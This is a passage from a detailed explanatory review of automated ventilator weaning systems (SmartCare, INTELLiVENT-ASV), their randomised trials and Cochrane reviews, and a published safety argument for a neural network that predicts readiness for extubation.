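The carbon dioxide reading is supposed to reveal some of these errors, but it tends to be too low. Galia and colleagues compared it with 80 blood samples and found that blood levels were 10 mmHg higher on average, with wide variation. Suppose the invented woman receives morphine that afternoon. Her breathing slows to 12 breaths a minute of 280 ml each, and her exhaled carbon dioxide is measured at 50 mmHg. The 2011 table classifies this as hyperventilation, so the ventilator lowers her support. If her blood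 level is 60 mmHg, she was already breathing far too little.

Other safeguards should catch such a sudden drop. Dräger recommends an alarm that sounds when the total air breathed per minute falls by a quarter. But that alarm is separate from the weaning rules and depends on staff to set its limit. A safety case for SmartCare would have to cover the alarms and the nurses as well as the algorithm.

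Sensors can also fail outright. Moisture or dirt can produce absurd carbon dioxide values, though Galia and colleagues found only 32 in 74,777 measurements, 21 of them from one patient. If someone switches off carbon dioxide monitoring, SmartCare interrupts the session and the ventilator continues at the last pressure it set. That pressure may be too low if SmartCare's last change was a reduction.

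Dräger and the 2008 paper both restrict which patients should use SmartCare. It is meant for patients who have a stable circulation and adequate oxygen and who start their own breaths. Burns, Lellouche and Lessard do not recommend it for patients with neurological conditions that affect the control of breathing, heavy sedation, severe agitation, severe airway spasm, or severe nerve or muscle disease. For patients with serious COPD, Dräger asks staff to consider carefully whether to use SmartCare, and to watch the patient closely if they do. Many of these patients are hard to wean by any method, so the restrictions limit the use of automation in the most difficult cases.

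Screening also misses some unsuitable patients. In the Melbourne trial, staff judged SmartCare incompatible with 14% of the patients assigned to it. These patients had all met the entry criteria, but their unstable breathing repeatedly drove the support to high levels.

### The randomised trials

Lellouche and colleagues published the first large trial in 2006, with 144 patients in five European centres. Weaning took about two days less with SmartCare than with doctors who followed local guidelines, though later papers give different medians (a fall from 4 days to 2 according to Burns, Lellouche and Lessard, and from 5 to 3 according to the Melbourne researchers). Within 72 hours, 16% of the SmartCare patients and 22% of the others needed the breathing tube put back, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

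An Australian trial did not reproduce this result. Rose, Presneill and colleagues (2008), in *A randomised, controlled trial of conventional versus automated weaning from mechanical ventilation*, assigned 102 patients in one Melbourne unit to SmartCare or to the unit's nurses, who worked without a written protocol. The median time to successful extubation was 43 hours with SmartCare and 40 with the nurses, even though SmartCare changed the pressure support 34 times in a typical patient and the nurses 7 times. Of the 51 SmartCare patients, 31 waited more than an hour for extubation after meeting the criteria for separation, most often because they were not conscious enough, and adjusting the pressure support could not have shortened that wait.

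Five SmartCare patients in Melbourne died before successful extubation, compared with none in the other group (P = 0.06). With so few deaths, it is impossible to tell whether the difference reflects a real hazard or chance. Reintubations within 48 hours were almost equal, at five and six.

The largest trial compared SmartCare with a written protocol in 300 surgical intensive care patients (Schädler, Engel and colleagues, 2012, *Automatic Control of Pressure Support for Ventilator Weaning*). *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) pooled this trial with others in surgical patients and found no evidence that automation shortened their weaning.

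SmartCare again did better in a Canadian pilot trial. *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)* (Burns, Meade and colleagues, 2009) describes the plan to compare SmartCare with a written protocol in eight hospitals, using the same sedation guide for both groups. Eligible patients could manage on partial support but had failed a breathing trial or were not ready for one. The finished trial had 92 patients. Relias Media's *Automated Weaning* reports that the SmartCare group passed a breathing trial and reached successful extubation significantly sooner. The pilot's main purpose, though, was to see whether staff would follow the protocols.

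### The 2014 Cochrane review

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed SmartCare in 2014 and automated weaning systems in general in 2025. The 2014 review, *SmartCare™ versus non-automated weaning strategies for weaning time* (Burns, Lellouche and colleagues), found ten trials with 654 participants. Burns and Lellouche had each led one of the trials.

| Outcome | Average difference with SmartCare | 95% confidence interval |
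|---|---|---|
| Weaning time | 2.7 days shorter | 1.4 to 4.0 days |
| Time to successful extubation | 1.0 day shorter | 0.1 to 1.9 days |
| Total time on the ventilator | 1.7 days shorter | 0.0 to 3.3 days |
| Stay in intensive care | 5.7 days shorter | 0.9 to 10.5 days |

The review found no effect on deaths or reintubation, and rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality. It also estimated that patients got off the ventilator successfully one day sooner but left intensive care nearly six days sooner, which is hard to reconcile. The two estimates came from different sets of trials, and a few very long stays can greatly shift the average in a small trial. The 2015 review by Rose and colleagues used a method that gives long stays less weight, and estimated that SmartCare cut weaning time by 28% (confidence interval 7% to 49%).

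The 2014 total of 654 patients also looks too small to include the whole Schädler trial. That trial's 300 patients and those from the European, Melbourne and Canadian trials add up to 638, which would leave 16 for the other six trials. The review therefore seems to have left out most or all of the largest trial, which studied a group of patients for whom automation has shown no clear benefit.

### Does the benefit depend on how good ordinary care was?

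The Melbourne researchers suggested that SmartCare could add little in their unit because every patient had a dedicated nurse on every shift, 70% of the nurses had a specialist qualification, and they could reassess a patient at any time. In the European trial, staff in the comparison group checked readiness for extubation between one and three times a day, so a machine that checks every few minutes had more delay to remove.

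A Brazilian trial appears to fit this explanation, but differences in protocol could also account for its result. In *Smart Care™ versus respiratory physiotherapy–driven manual weaning for critically ill adult patients*, Taniguchi, Victor and colleagues (2015) randomised 70 patients in São Paulo. Median weaning time was 60 minutes with physiotherapists and 110 minutes with SmartCare, a difference they credit to the "human brains behind the decisions". But SmartCare's breathing trial lasts at least an hour, while the physiotherapists could finish theirs in 30 minutes. The physiotherapists also extubated at a typical PEEP of 8, a level at which SmartCare would not have started its trial. The patients were nearly ready for extubation when they entered the study, and total time on the ventilator did not differ significantly between the groups.

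The Canadian result is evidence against this explanation, since SmartCare was faster there than a written protocol. The pooled analyses are inconsistent. The 2014 Cochrane review suggested a larger gain in weaning time against written protocols than against care without one, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. The 2015 review's main analysis of automated systems found no difference between these two comparisons, but its reanalysis in plain hours found a saving only against care without a protocol.

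However, whether a unit has a protocol is a poor measure of its quality of care. Melbourne had no protocol, so these analyses group it, despite its specialist nurses, with units where staff may have had far less time for each patient. Melbourne's patients may also have been easier to wean than the European patients regardless of staffing, because nearly half were trauma cases and none had COPD.

The staffing explanation is plausible, but none of these trials tested it directly. A trial could do so by randomising similar patients to SmartCare or ordinary care, in units with one nurse per patient and in units with one nurse for three, and comparing SmartCare's gains in the two settings. Until someone does that, a hospital with few nurses cannot assume that Melbourne's result applies to it. It also cannot assume that SmartCare would be as safe there, because the system relies on staff to notice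 when morphine is slowing a patient's breathing.

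## INTELLiVENT-ASV: fuller automation and the ACTiVE trial

SmartCare mainly adjusts pressure support. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators, controls most of the settings, including inspired oxygen and PEEP. Staff can switch it on soon after intubation. It can also start a breathing trial, but a clinician still decides when to remove the tube. In ACTiVE, a randomised trial with 1,201 patients, INTELLiVENT-ASV did not increase ventilator-free days.

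### Carbon dioxide and oxygen

A clinician enters the patient's sex and height, which the ventilator uses to calculate a predicted body weight, and selects a condition if one applies: acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe lung injury), chronically high carbon dioxide, or brain injury. The ventilator then works towards target ranges for exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen saturation. In ACTiVE, these were usually 35–45 mmHg for carbon dioxide and 92–96% for oxygen saturation, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a 2026 review of the trial for intensive care clinicians.

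INTELLiVENT-ASV uses carbon dioxide readings to set how much air the patient gets each minute. According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), while the patient makes no effort to breathe, the ventilator compares the second-highest reading from eight breaths with a target range. It delivers more air per minute if the reading is above the range and less if it is below. The air delivered per minute is kept between 70% and 200% of a standard amount, which for an adult is about 100 ml per minute for each kilogram of predicted weight.

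Once the patient has started five breaths in a row herself, the ventilator adjusts its support based on her breathing rate instead, provided that her carbon dioxide is not too high and nobody has selected "brain injury". It gives more support when she breathes fast and less when she breathes slowly.

A separate loop controls oxygen. If saturation is too low, the ventilator can raise the inspired oxygen by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds and PEEP by 1 cmH2O every six minutes. It lowers inspired oxygen more slowly than it raises it.

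### The breath that takes least work

The same amount of air per minute can come in many small breaths or a few large ones. Large breaths take more work to stretch the lungs, while small breaths waste effort because part of each one, the dead space, only fills the windpipe and larger airways. Karjaghli and Saihi (2023), in *Adaptive support ventilation modes*, an article on Hamilton's website, trace the ventilator's method for balancing the two to an equation that Otis, Fenn and Rahn published in 1950.

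In the simplest form of their model, stretching the lungs takes a power of ½*EfV*² and moving air through the airways takes ¼π²*Rf*²*V*². Here *f* is the number of breaths per second, *V* the size of each breath, *E* the stiffness of the lungs and *R* the resistance of the airways. Each breath must carry its share of the fresh air the patient needs (*VA*, in litres per second) plus the dead space (*VD*, in litres), so *V* = *VA*/*f* + *VD*. Minimising the total power then gives the best breathing rate:

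*f* = (√(1 + 4π² × *RC* × *VA*/*VD*) − 1) / (2π² × *RC*)

*RC* is *R* divided by *E*, a time in seconds that indicates how quickly the lungs empty. The ventilator measures it on every breath.

The invented 70-year-old woman is deeply sedated on her first day. This example assumes that her predicted weight is 55 kg, her dead space is 0.12 litres and she needs 4.8 litres of fresh air a minute, or 0.08 a second. For *RC*, it uses 0.50 seconds, the median for ARDS patients that Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013) reported in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*. The square root is 3.76, so *f* is 2.76 / 9.87 = 0.28 breaths a second, or about 17 a minute. Each breath is about 410 ml, or 7.4 ml per kilogram.

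For a COPD patient with the median *RC* of 0.91 seconds, the calculation would give 13 breaths a minute of 480 ml each. Arnal and colleagues saw the same pattern at the bedside, where the ventilator gave COPD patients slower, larger breaths than it gave ARDS patients.

Large breaths can injure the lungs, so the breath that takes the least work is not necessarily the safest. Karjaghli and Saihi cite a study of ten patients with lung injury in whom an earlier version of the mode increased the average breath from 6.5 to 9.0 ml per kilogram, above the 6 to 8 advised by the hospital's guideline. In 2017 Hamilton added a second equation, which minimises the force of each breath and leads to smaller breaths, so current ventilators will not give exactly the result calculated above. A bench test against the first equation would not have revealed the problem, because the equation correctly minimised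 the work of breathing, which was the wrong quantity to minimise.

### How Quick Wean lowers and restores support

The weaning function, Quick Wean, is off by default, and Hamilton requires a clinician to assess the patient before turning it on. Once on, it allows up to 5 mmHg more carbon dioxide and a faster breathing rate. While the patient breathes on her own and her rate stays within limits, it lowers the target volume of air per minute to 70% of the standard amount, by at most one percentage point per breath. A fall from 120% to 70% could take as few as 50 breaths, whereas SmartCare waits at least 15 minutes between reductions.

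The upper limit on breathing rate is the calculated best rate plus a margin that shrinks as the target falls. If the best rate is 17 and the target is 120%, the limit is 29 breaths a minute without Quick Wean and 35 with it. At a target of 70%, the simplified formula gives the hypothetical patient a best rate of 11 and a limit of about 21. If she is breathing 25 times a minute, the ventilator should therefore stop lowering support well before the target reaches 70%.

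Quick Wean also checks continuously whether she is ready for a breathing trial. The default adult criteria include no more than 40% oxygen, a PEEP of 8 cmH2O or less, pressure support of 12 or less, and a breathing rate of 35 or less. She must meet them for 30 minutes, though the ventilator ignores lapses of up to three minutes. If staff have enabled automatic trials, which are also off by default, one can then start between 8 am and 8 pm. During the trial, the target drops to 25% of the standard amount.

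Hamilton Medical describes the default settings as "consensus based" and lets hospitals change many of them, but not the limit of 105 on the rapid shallow breathing index, the measure that Roberts and colleagues suggest clinicians don't need. The criteria do not include consciousness, so a drowsy patient can qualify.

Several events make the ventilator restore support or stop reducing it:

| Event | Response |
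|---|---|
| Breathing rate above the limit | More air per minute |
| Carbon dioxide more than 3 mmHg above its limit, or five machine-started breaths in a row | Carbon dioxide, not breathing rate, controls the amount of air again |
| Oxygen saturation below its range | More oxygen, more PEEP or both |
| Oxygen saturation dangerously low | 100% oxygen at once |
| A measurement outside its limits for too long during a breathing trial | The trial ends and the previous support returns |
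| No reliable carbon dioxide reading for 30 seconds | An alarm sounds and the target stays fixed, at 100% or more |

INTELLiVENT-ASV responds more safely to a lost carbon dioxide signal than SmartCare, which leaves the pressure wherever it was. But an incorrect signal is still a hazard. The hypothetical woman on morphine, for example, had an exhaled carbon dioxide reading of 50 mmHg when her blood level was 60. With Quick Wean on, 50 may be within the permitted range, so the reading alone would not make the ventilator increase support. The ventilator should still help her by giving backup breaths when she does not start her own. Hamilton also tells staff to compare exhaled readings with blood samples and to monitor the patient with separate equipment.

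### The 2025 Cochrane review

Arnal and colleagues used the system on 100 patients in Toulon for a total of 392 days. They reported no safety problems and never had a medical need to switch to another mode. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the patients did better or worse than they would have under ordinary care. Evidence on that comes from randomised trials.

The July 2025 Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues covered 62 trials of 11 automated systems, with 5,052 participants, all but 218 of them adults. Automation shortened ventilation by 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%). The researchers averaged the logarithm of the hours to limit the effect of very long stays, and found a difference of −0.28, which converts to a ratio of *e*^−0.28 = 0.76. For adults, the reduction was about 1.7 days, according to Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people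 spend on breathing machines*.

| Outcome | Risk with automation relative to other weaning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.94 | 0.82 to 1.07 |
| Reintubation | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Tracheostomy | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.91 |

Rose and colleagues rated the certainty of all these findings as moderate and wrote that hospitals should consider adopting such systems for adults. But the trials were small, with about 80 participants on average, and their results for time on the ventilator varied far more than chance would explain. The average effect combines different machines, patients and kinds of ordinary care, so it does not predict what one system will do in one hospital. The review's search for trials ended in February 2024, before ACTiVE had finished.

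### ACTiVE

Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) set out the plan for ACTiVE in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*. They expected INTELLiVENT-ASV to shorten ventilation by 1.5 days without changing mortality. Patients entered the trial within an hour of starting ventilation in intensive care if doctors expected them to need it for more than a day. The researchers advised staff to use Quick Wean for everyone in the automated group but let clinicians decide whether to use automatic breathing trials. Staff ventilated the other group with conventional modes under a written protocol and could not use SmartCare or other automated modes.

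JAMA published the results online in December 2025. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) covers seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland, with 602 patients in the automated group and 599 in the conventional group. The additional figures on survivors and deaths come from The Bottom Line.

| Outcome | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
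|---|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 days longer (0.0 to 1.4) |
| Deaths by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% | Hazard ratio 1.04 (0.86 to 1.25) |

The median and the odds ratio in the first row can both be true because they summarise the data differently. The automated group has the higher median number of ventilator-free days, but an odds ratio below 1 would normally mean that its patients tended to have fewer.

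A median depends only on the patient in the middle. More than a third of the patients in each group died and scored 0, so the middle patient ranked not far above them. That patient survived but needed about 11 days of ventilation, longer than roughly four in five survivors did. A half-day difference between the two groups' middle patients is weak evidence about the other patients.

An odds ratio for a score like this usually compares the two groups across the whole ranking. If 50 of every 100 conventional patients reached a certain number of ventilator-free days, a ratio of 0.91 would mean that about 48 of every 100 automated patients reached it, with a confidence interval of 44 to 51. Survivors in the automated group were also ventilated for longer, and the group's death rate was slightly higher. None of these differences is statistically significant, but they give no sign that the system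 was faster.

### Why the small trials looked better

ACTiVE may have been too small to detect the benefit. Botta and colleagues chose its sample size assuming an average of 20 ventilator-free days. But 37% of patients scored 0, so the average could not have exceeded 17.6 even if everyone else had left the ventilator at once. The scores were therefore more spread out than planned, which made a difference of 1.5 days harder to detect. The trial's size cannot be the whole explanation, because a 24% reduction would have taken about 0.6 days off the survivors' 2.6 days on the ventilator, and the confidence interval for survivors excludes all but a negligible reduction.

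A better explanation is that the conventional group had unusually good care. According to The Bottom Line, staff assessed readiness for extubation at least three times a day in both groups and encouraged daily breaks in sedation, whereas many WEAN SAFE patients waited days for a first attempt at separation. The ventilator therefore had little delay to remove, the same explanation the Melbourne researchers gave for SmartCare. Clinicians also made the final decision on extubation in both groups, so the ventilator could not shorten any wait for that decision.

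NEJM Clinician notes that most earlier studies of closed-loop systems were small or took place in units with variable practices. Small trials can also exaggerate a benefit, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results. The 62 trials could therefore reflect both real gains in units with slower weaning and some exaggeration. ACTiVE cannot separate the two, because it had no group under looser care.

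The mix of patients may also matter. Only about a third were on a ventilator because of respiratory failure, while a quarter had had a cardiac arrest and another quarter had neurological problems. Many patients in the last two groups need their brain to recover before they can come off the ventilator, and better control of breathing will not speed that up. According to Hamilton's manual, Quick Wean is also unavailable when staff select "brain injury". If they selected it for most of the neurological patients, a sizeable part of the automated group never had automated weaning. However, the planned subgroup analyses, including one for cardiac arrest, found no group in which the system clearly worked better, although such analyses often miss moderate differences.

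Finally, 313 of the 1,514 randomised patients (21%) are missing from the results. The researchers had to start within an hour, so they asked for written consent afterwards and excluded patients without it. The losses were similar in the two groups, at 150 and 163, and arose from consent rules, not from doctors' judgments about who was doing well. But if 30% of the missing automated patients and 40% of the missing conventional ones died, the overall death rates would be 35.8% in the automated group and 37.3% in the conventional group. There is no particular reason to expect such a gap, but the difference in ACTiVE was so small that including the missing patients could easily reverse it.

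### Scoring each breath

In ACTiVE, the automated system did score better on "ventilation quality". The researchers classified breaths from an early 24-hour period into optimal, acceptable or critical zones, using breath size, airway pressure, exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation. The odds of a breath being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high with INTELLiVENT-ASV (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 1.57). The Bottom Line reports that 26.9% of breaths were in the critical zone with INTELLiVENT-ASV, against 45.0% with conventional ventilation. It also gives the difference as 24.6 percentage points, although the two percentages are 18.1 points apart.

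These data cover only 13% of the patients, or about 156 people, because recording every breath required a device that only some centres could connect. Patients in those centres may not represent the rest. The confidence interval is narrow for so few people, probably because each person contributed thousands of breaths. Additional breaths from the same patient provide little information about other patients.

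The choice of measurements also favours the machine, because the zones score the same four quantities that INTELLiVENT-ASV manages. It continuously adjusts the ventilator to keep carbon dioxide and oxygen within set ranges, and it limits breath size and pressure. A high score is therefore good evidence that the controller does what its designers intended. That verifies the controller, but validating it would require evidence that patients do better because their breaths stay in the experts' zones. In ACTiVE, better scores did not come with shorter ventilation or fewer deaths.

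An earlier trial in 24 ARDS patients, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, shows how much a comparison of ventilation modes depends on the choice of measurement. The automated group spent 78% of the time in the optimal zone for oxygen saturation, compared with 44% for the conventional group, but the groups did not differ on the other measurements. The automated breaths were slightly larger, at 7.9 ml per kilogram compared with 7.2, so a panel that cared most about small breaths could have preferred conventional ventilation.

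### Does ACTiVE show that the system is safe?

The Bottom Line concludes that ACTiVE "establishes safety of automated closed-loop modes", and Hamilton Medical says that international studies have demonstrated the system's safety. ACTiVE offers some reassurance. Extubation failure, collapsed lungs and pneumonia were no more common with INTELLiVENT-ASV. Severe lack of oxygen affected 16.0% of patients on automated ventilation and 21.1% of the others, and fewer patients on automated ventilation needed rescue treatment such as being turned face down. Those two differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes tested.

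But the effect on mortality is uncertain. The best estimate is close to no difference, but given the conventional group's death rate of 36.5%, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio includes anything from about 4 fewer deaths per 100 patients with INTELLiVENT-ASV to about 7 more. ACTiVE therefore cannot rule out 7 extra deaths per 100 patients, and few hospitals would call a ventilator safe if it might cause that many.

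The researchers designed ACTiVE as a superiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is better. (PubMed, the US medical database, labels it an "equivalence trial", which does not match its protocol.) When a superiority trial finds no significant difference, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new treatment is at most slightly worse. Researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse would be acceptable, and the whole confidence interval has to stay within it. If the margin for ACTiVE had been five extra deaths per 100 patients, the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

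The Cochrane review narrows the range of possible effects on mortality for closed-loop systems in general, since the upper end of its interval is a 7% relative increase in deaths. But that estimate pools 11 systems, and most of the patients were less severely ill than those in ACTiVE. The review's 38 trials with mortality data recorded 618 deaths among 3,620 people, while ACTiVE alone recorded about 440 among 1,201.

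Trials of this size also reveal little about rare failures. Even if no controller had made a harmful decision for any of the 602 patients on automated ventilation, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. ACTiVE was also not well suited to detecting such decisions. Botta and colleagues did not expect study-related serious adverse events, because both methods were already in common use. The safety board monitored complications such as pneumonia and severe lack of oxygen, which can have many causes. The trial counted extubation failure only if the tube was reinserted within 24 hours, so it missed later failures that a 48- or 72-hour limit would catch. It also excluded patients with a body mass index above 40 and those with nerve or muscle diseases that prolong ventilation.

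The system's most likely benefit is now less work for staff, which makes its safety even more important. In the trial of 24 ARDS patients, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 17 without it. A hospital that is short of nurses might use the system for this reason even if outcomes were the same, but it would first need evidence that patients do no worse. With a death rate like ACTiVE's, a trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out five extra deaths per 100, assuming the two methods are equal. Ruling out two extra deaths per 100 would take about 18,000 patients.

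## The York and Bradford model: a partial safety case for predicting readiness for extubation

Few developers could run a trial with thousands of patients, and none could finish one before their system's first use, so a safety case has to rely on other evidence at first. Researchers in York and Bradford have published part of such a case for a neural network that predicts whether a ventilated patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. The network dates from 2021, and they had not used it in patient care when they published the argument. They set out each claim next to its evidence, so outsiders can check whether the evidence supports it.

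Jia (2021) developed the study for a doctoral thesis at York, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*. The supervisors were Ibrahim Habli, who works on safety engineering, and Tom Lawton, the Bradford intensive care consultant.

### 2,299 patients who all did well

Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. They started with 8,860 admissions of ventilated patients and removed about 1,500, nearly all because the patient died in hospital. They then removed 4,643 with missing or plainly wrong values, 249 in which extubation failed (the tube was put back within 48 hours) and 137 in which the patient was ventilated for less than eight hours, probably after routine surgery. That left 2,299 admissions. They used 1,839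 to train the network, 229 to tune it and 231 to test it.

Each patient has one record per hour with 25 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood oxygen, a sedation score, the ventilator's settings and mode, and the result of any spontaneous breathing trial. The network turns these inputs into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue, and a lower score means that the patient is ready for extubation within the hour. A clinician then decides what to do, so the model is decision support, at level 1 on the scale that Festor and colleagues use.

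On the test patients, the network's classifications matched the records 86% of the time. Of the hours it classed as ready, 82% were labelled ready in the data, and it identified 86% of all the hours labelled ready.

These figures depend on the 0.5 threshold, so researchers also report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "ready" hour as more ready than a randomly chosen "not ready" hour. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The network scored 0.94, so it ranked about 94 of every 100 such pairs correctly. But many of these pairs are easy for a doctor to tell apart, such as an hour from a deeply sedated patient's second day and an hour from an alert patient just before extubation.

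### The argument, goal by goal

Jia, McDermid and colleagues built a partial safety argument around the network in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021, revised 2022). They presented it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw safety arguments as trees. Rectangles contain goals, which are claims that need support. Slanted boxes explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, circles refer to evidence, and diamonds mark goals that still need work.

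The top goal, G0, is that the model meets its safety requirement that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The argument for G0 follows the stages of development, from data (G1) through choice of algorithm (G2) and training (G3) to testing (G4). Testing divides into technical soundness (G5), performance (G6) and clinical validation (G7), and clinical validation divides into robustness (G9) and clinical association (G10).

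| Goals | Claim | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The data are in the right format, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | Everything |
| G2, G8 | The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability, and the network outperforms models that people can read directly | AUC comparison | – |
| G3, G15 | Training, and the choice between trained models, respect the requirement | Influence functions | Other training choices |
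| G5 | The software is technically sound | None | Everything |
| G6 | The model performs well | AUC comparison | – |
| G9, G11, G12 | The model is robust, shown by a suitable method on one patient | Counterfactual examples | All other patients |
| G10, G13, G14 | Predictions rest on clinically valid factors, shown by a suitable method and supported by clinical evidence | Feature ranking, literature, clinicians' opinions | – |

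G1 would be hard to complete with these data. The researchers excluded 63% of the adults who had survived to discharge because of missing or wrong values, and patients with complete records may differ from the rest. They filled gaps with the patient's previous value or, if there was none, with a later one, which would not yet be available at the bedside.

G2 and G6 look better supported. In the safety paper, the network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights a person can inspect. Jia and colleagues write that an interpretable model should be preferred if it performs about as well, so this gap is the reason for accepting an opaque one.

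But the gap may be partly an artefact of how the AUCs were calculated. In the network paper, the AUC of each of the five rival methods is within one percentage point of its recall, the share of cases it finds. For example, the random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a recall of 77% and an AUC of 0.77, although its accuracy (87%) was slightly higher than the network's. This pattern would arise if the researchers had calculated the rivals' AUCs from yes-or-no answers and the network's from its full range of scores. Yes-or-no answers discard the ranking that AUC is meant to measure, so the rivals would look worse than they are. Jia and colleagues published their code, so someone could check. If logistic regression scored 0.90, G8 would still be true, but the case for an opaque model would be much weaker.

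### Influence functions and the failed extubations

Jia and colleagues had to decide whether to train the network on patients whose extubation failed. If the tube came out too early, training on that record leads the network to class a patient in that condition as ready. The team trained one network without these patients and another with them, then picked a test case that the two classed differently. Staff had kept this patient on the ventilator. The network trained without failed extubations classed the patient as not ready, while the other classed the patient as ready.

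To find out which training records had pushed the second network towards its answer, they used influence functions. The obvious method is to delete one record, retrain the network and see what changes, but that is impractical for a large dataset. An influence function estimates the effect of giving record *z* slightly more weight, without any retraining:

*I*(*z*, *z*test) = −∇*L*(*z*test, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

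*L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is about a record, and *θ* are the network's fitted parameters. The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the fitted values. If it curves sharply, one record cannot move the parameters far.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, the gradient is 3 for the test case and 2 for a training record, and *H* is 4. Then *I* = −(3 × 2)/4 = −1.5, so more weight on this record would reduce the error on the test case. If the record's gradient were −2, *I* would be +1.5 and the record would be harmful.

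Three of the 15 most harmful records for the test case came from patients with failed extubations. The influential records from such patients were more often harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded these patients, and this choice is the evidence for G15.

This evidence is weak. Extubation failed in about 10% of the patients, so 15 records drawn at random would include three or more failures about one time in six. The evidence also concerns a single test case, and including the failures changed the network's overall accuracy only slightly.

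Leaving out patients whose extubation failed also discards the clearest sign in the records that someone may have removed a tube too soon, one of the two errors the safety requirement is meant to prevent. The researchers could instead have kept these patients and relabelled the hours before the failure as "not ready".

### What the feature ranking shows

For G10, Jia and colleagues needed to show that the network relies on sensible clinical factors. They used DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference case and divides the difference among the 25 inputs. Averaged over the dataset, the sedation score mattered most, followed by inspired oxygen, ventilator mode, peak airway pressure and PEEP. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking reasonable, and several of the top inputs appear in a published weaning checklist.

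This would catch some gross errors, such as a network that had learned to rely on the patient's ethnicity, though it would not show that the network is equally accurate for every ethnic group. The network also learned from clinicians who presumably used similar checklists, so if it imitated them successfully, it would agree with the checklist whether or not they were right. For example, Pham and colleagues left consciousness out of their readiness criteria to avoid hiding delays caused by sedatives, but sedation ranks first in the network.

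The reference input is also strange because it combines the lowest value of every input in the dataset. It describes an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded blood pressure, the lowest blood oxygen and the deepest sedation. The network gives this patient a score of 0.13, well inside the range for extubation. That score is little evidence of how the network behaves in ordinary use, but the method measures every importance value relative to this reference. DeepLIFT also gives zero importance to any input at its minimum, as it did for one patient who was taking no breaths of her own.

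Jia and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation produced after the fact simplifies the model and describes what it does without justifying it. A clinician still has to judge whether the model's behaviour is right.

### One patient and three counterfactuals

The evidence for robustness comes from that same patient, a 78-year-old woman on 100% oxygen with a PEEP of 10 cmH2O. Her score was 0.93, so the network would keep her on the ventilator. The researchers used a program called DiCE to generate counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient that change the prediction. DiCE searches for versions that are close to the original and differ in few inputs. The table shows the inputs that matter most here.

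| | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired oxygen | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| PEEP (cmH2O) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Her own breaths per minute | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Breathing trial | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | Full support | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Number of inputs changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

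Jia and colleagues reason that a model is more robust if more has to change before its prediction flips. At least five inputs changed in each version, so they consider the model robust for this patient. They add that one patient is not enough, and leave G9 open.

Even for this patient, flipping the prediction may take fewer than five changes. The network paper used version 2 as its example and found that restoring the original blood oxygen level moved the score only from 0.168 to 0.169, so that change had been unnecessary. Version 3 includes two similarly small changes, with oxygen saturation going from 98% to 96% and the size of each breath from 541 to 560 ml. If those are unnecessary too, three changes would be enough: a lower PEEP, a different ventilator mode and a completed breathing trial. The researchers could test this by reversing the small changes one at a time.

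Versions 1 and 3 also reveal a possible hazard. In both, the woman has passed a breathing trial despite still being on 100% oxygen and taking no breaths of her own, and the network classes her as ready for extubation. The published criteria for starting a trial allow no more than 40% or 50% oxygen. DiCE made up these combinations, so they do not show how often the network would make this mistake with real patients, only that nothing in the network prevents it. A safety engineer could add a fixed rule that blocks any "ready" prediction for a patient on more than 50% oxygen.

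Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals might also help clinicians plan what to change so that a patient becomes ready. This could mislead, because the network has learned which settings accompany extubation and not what happens when someone changes them. Turning this woman's PEEP down to 5 would improve her score, but it might also collapse parts of her lungs. (How doctors respond to explanations in practice is a question for experiments.)

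### Learning from what the staff did

The weakest part of the argument is the label the network learned to predict. It records when staff in Boston removed the tube, which was not necessarily the best time.

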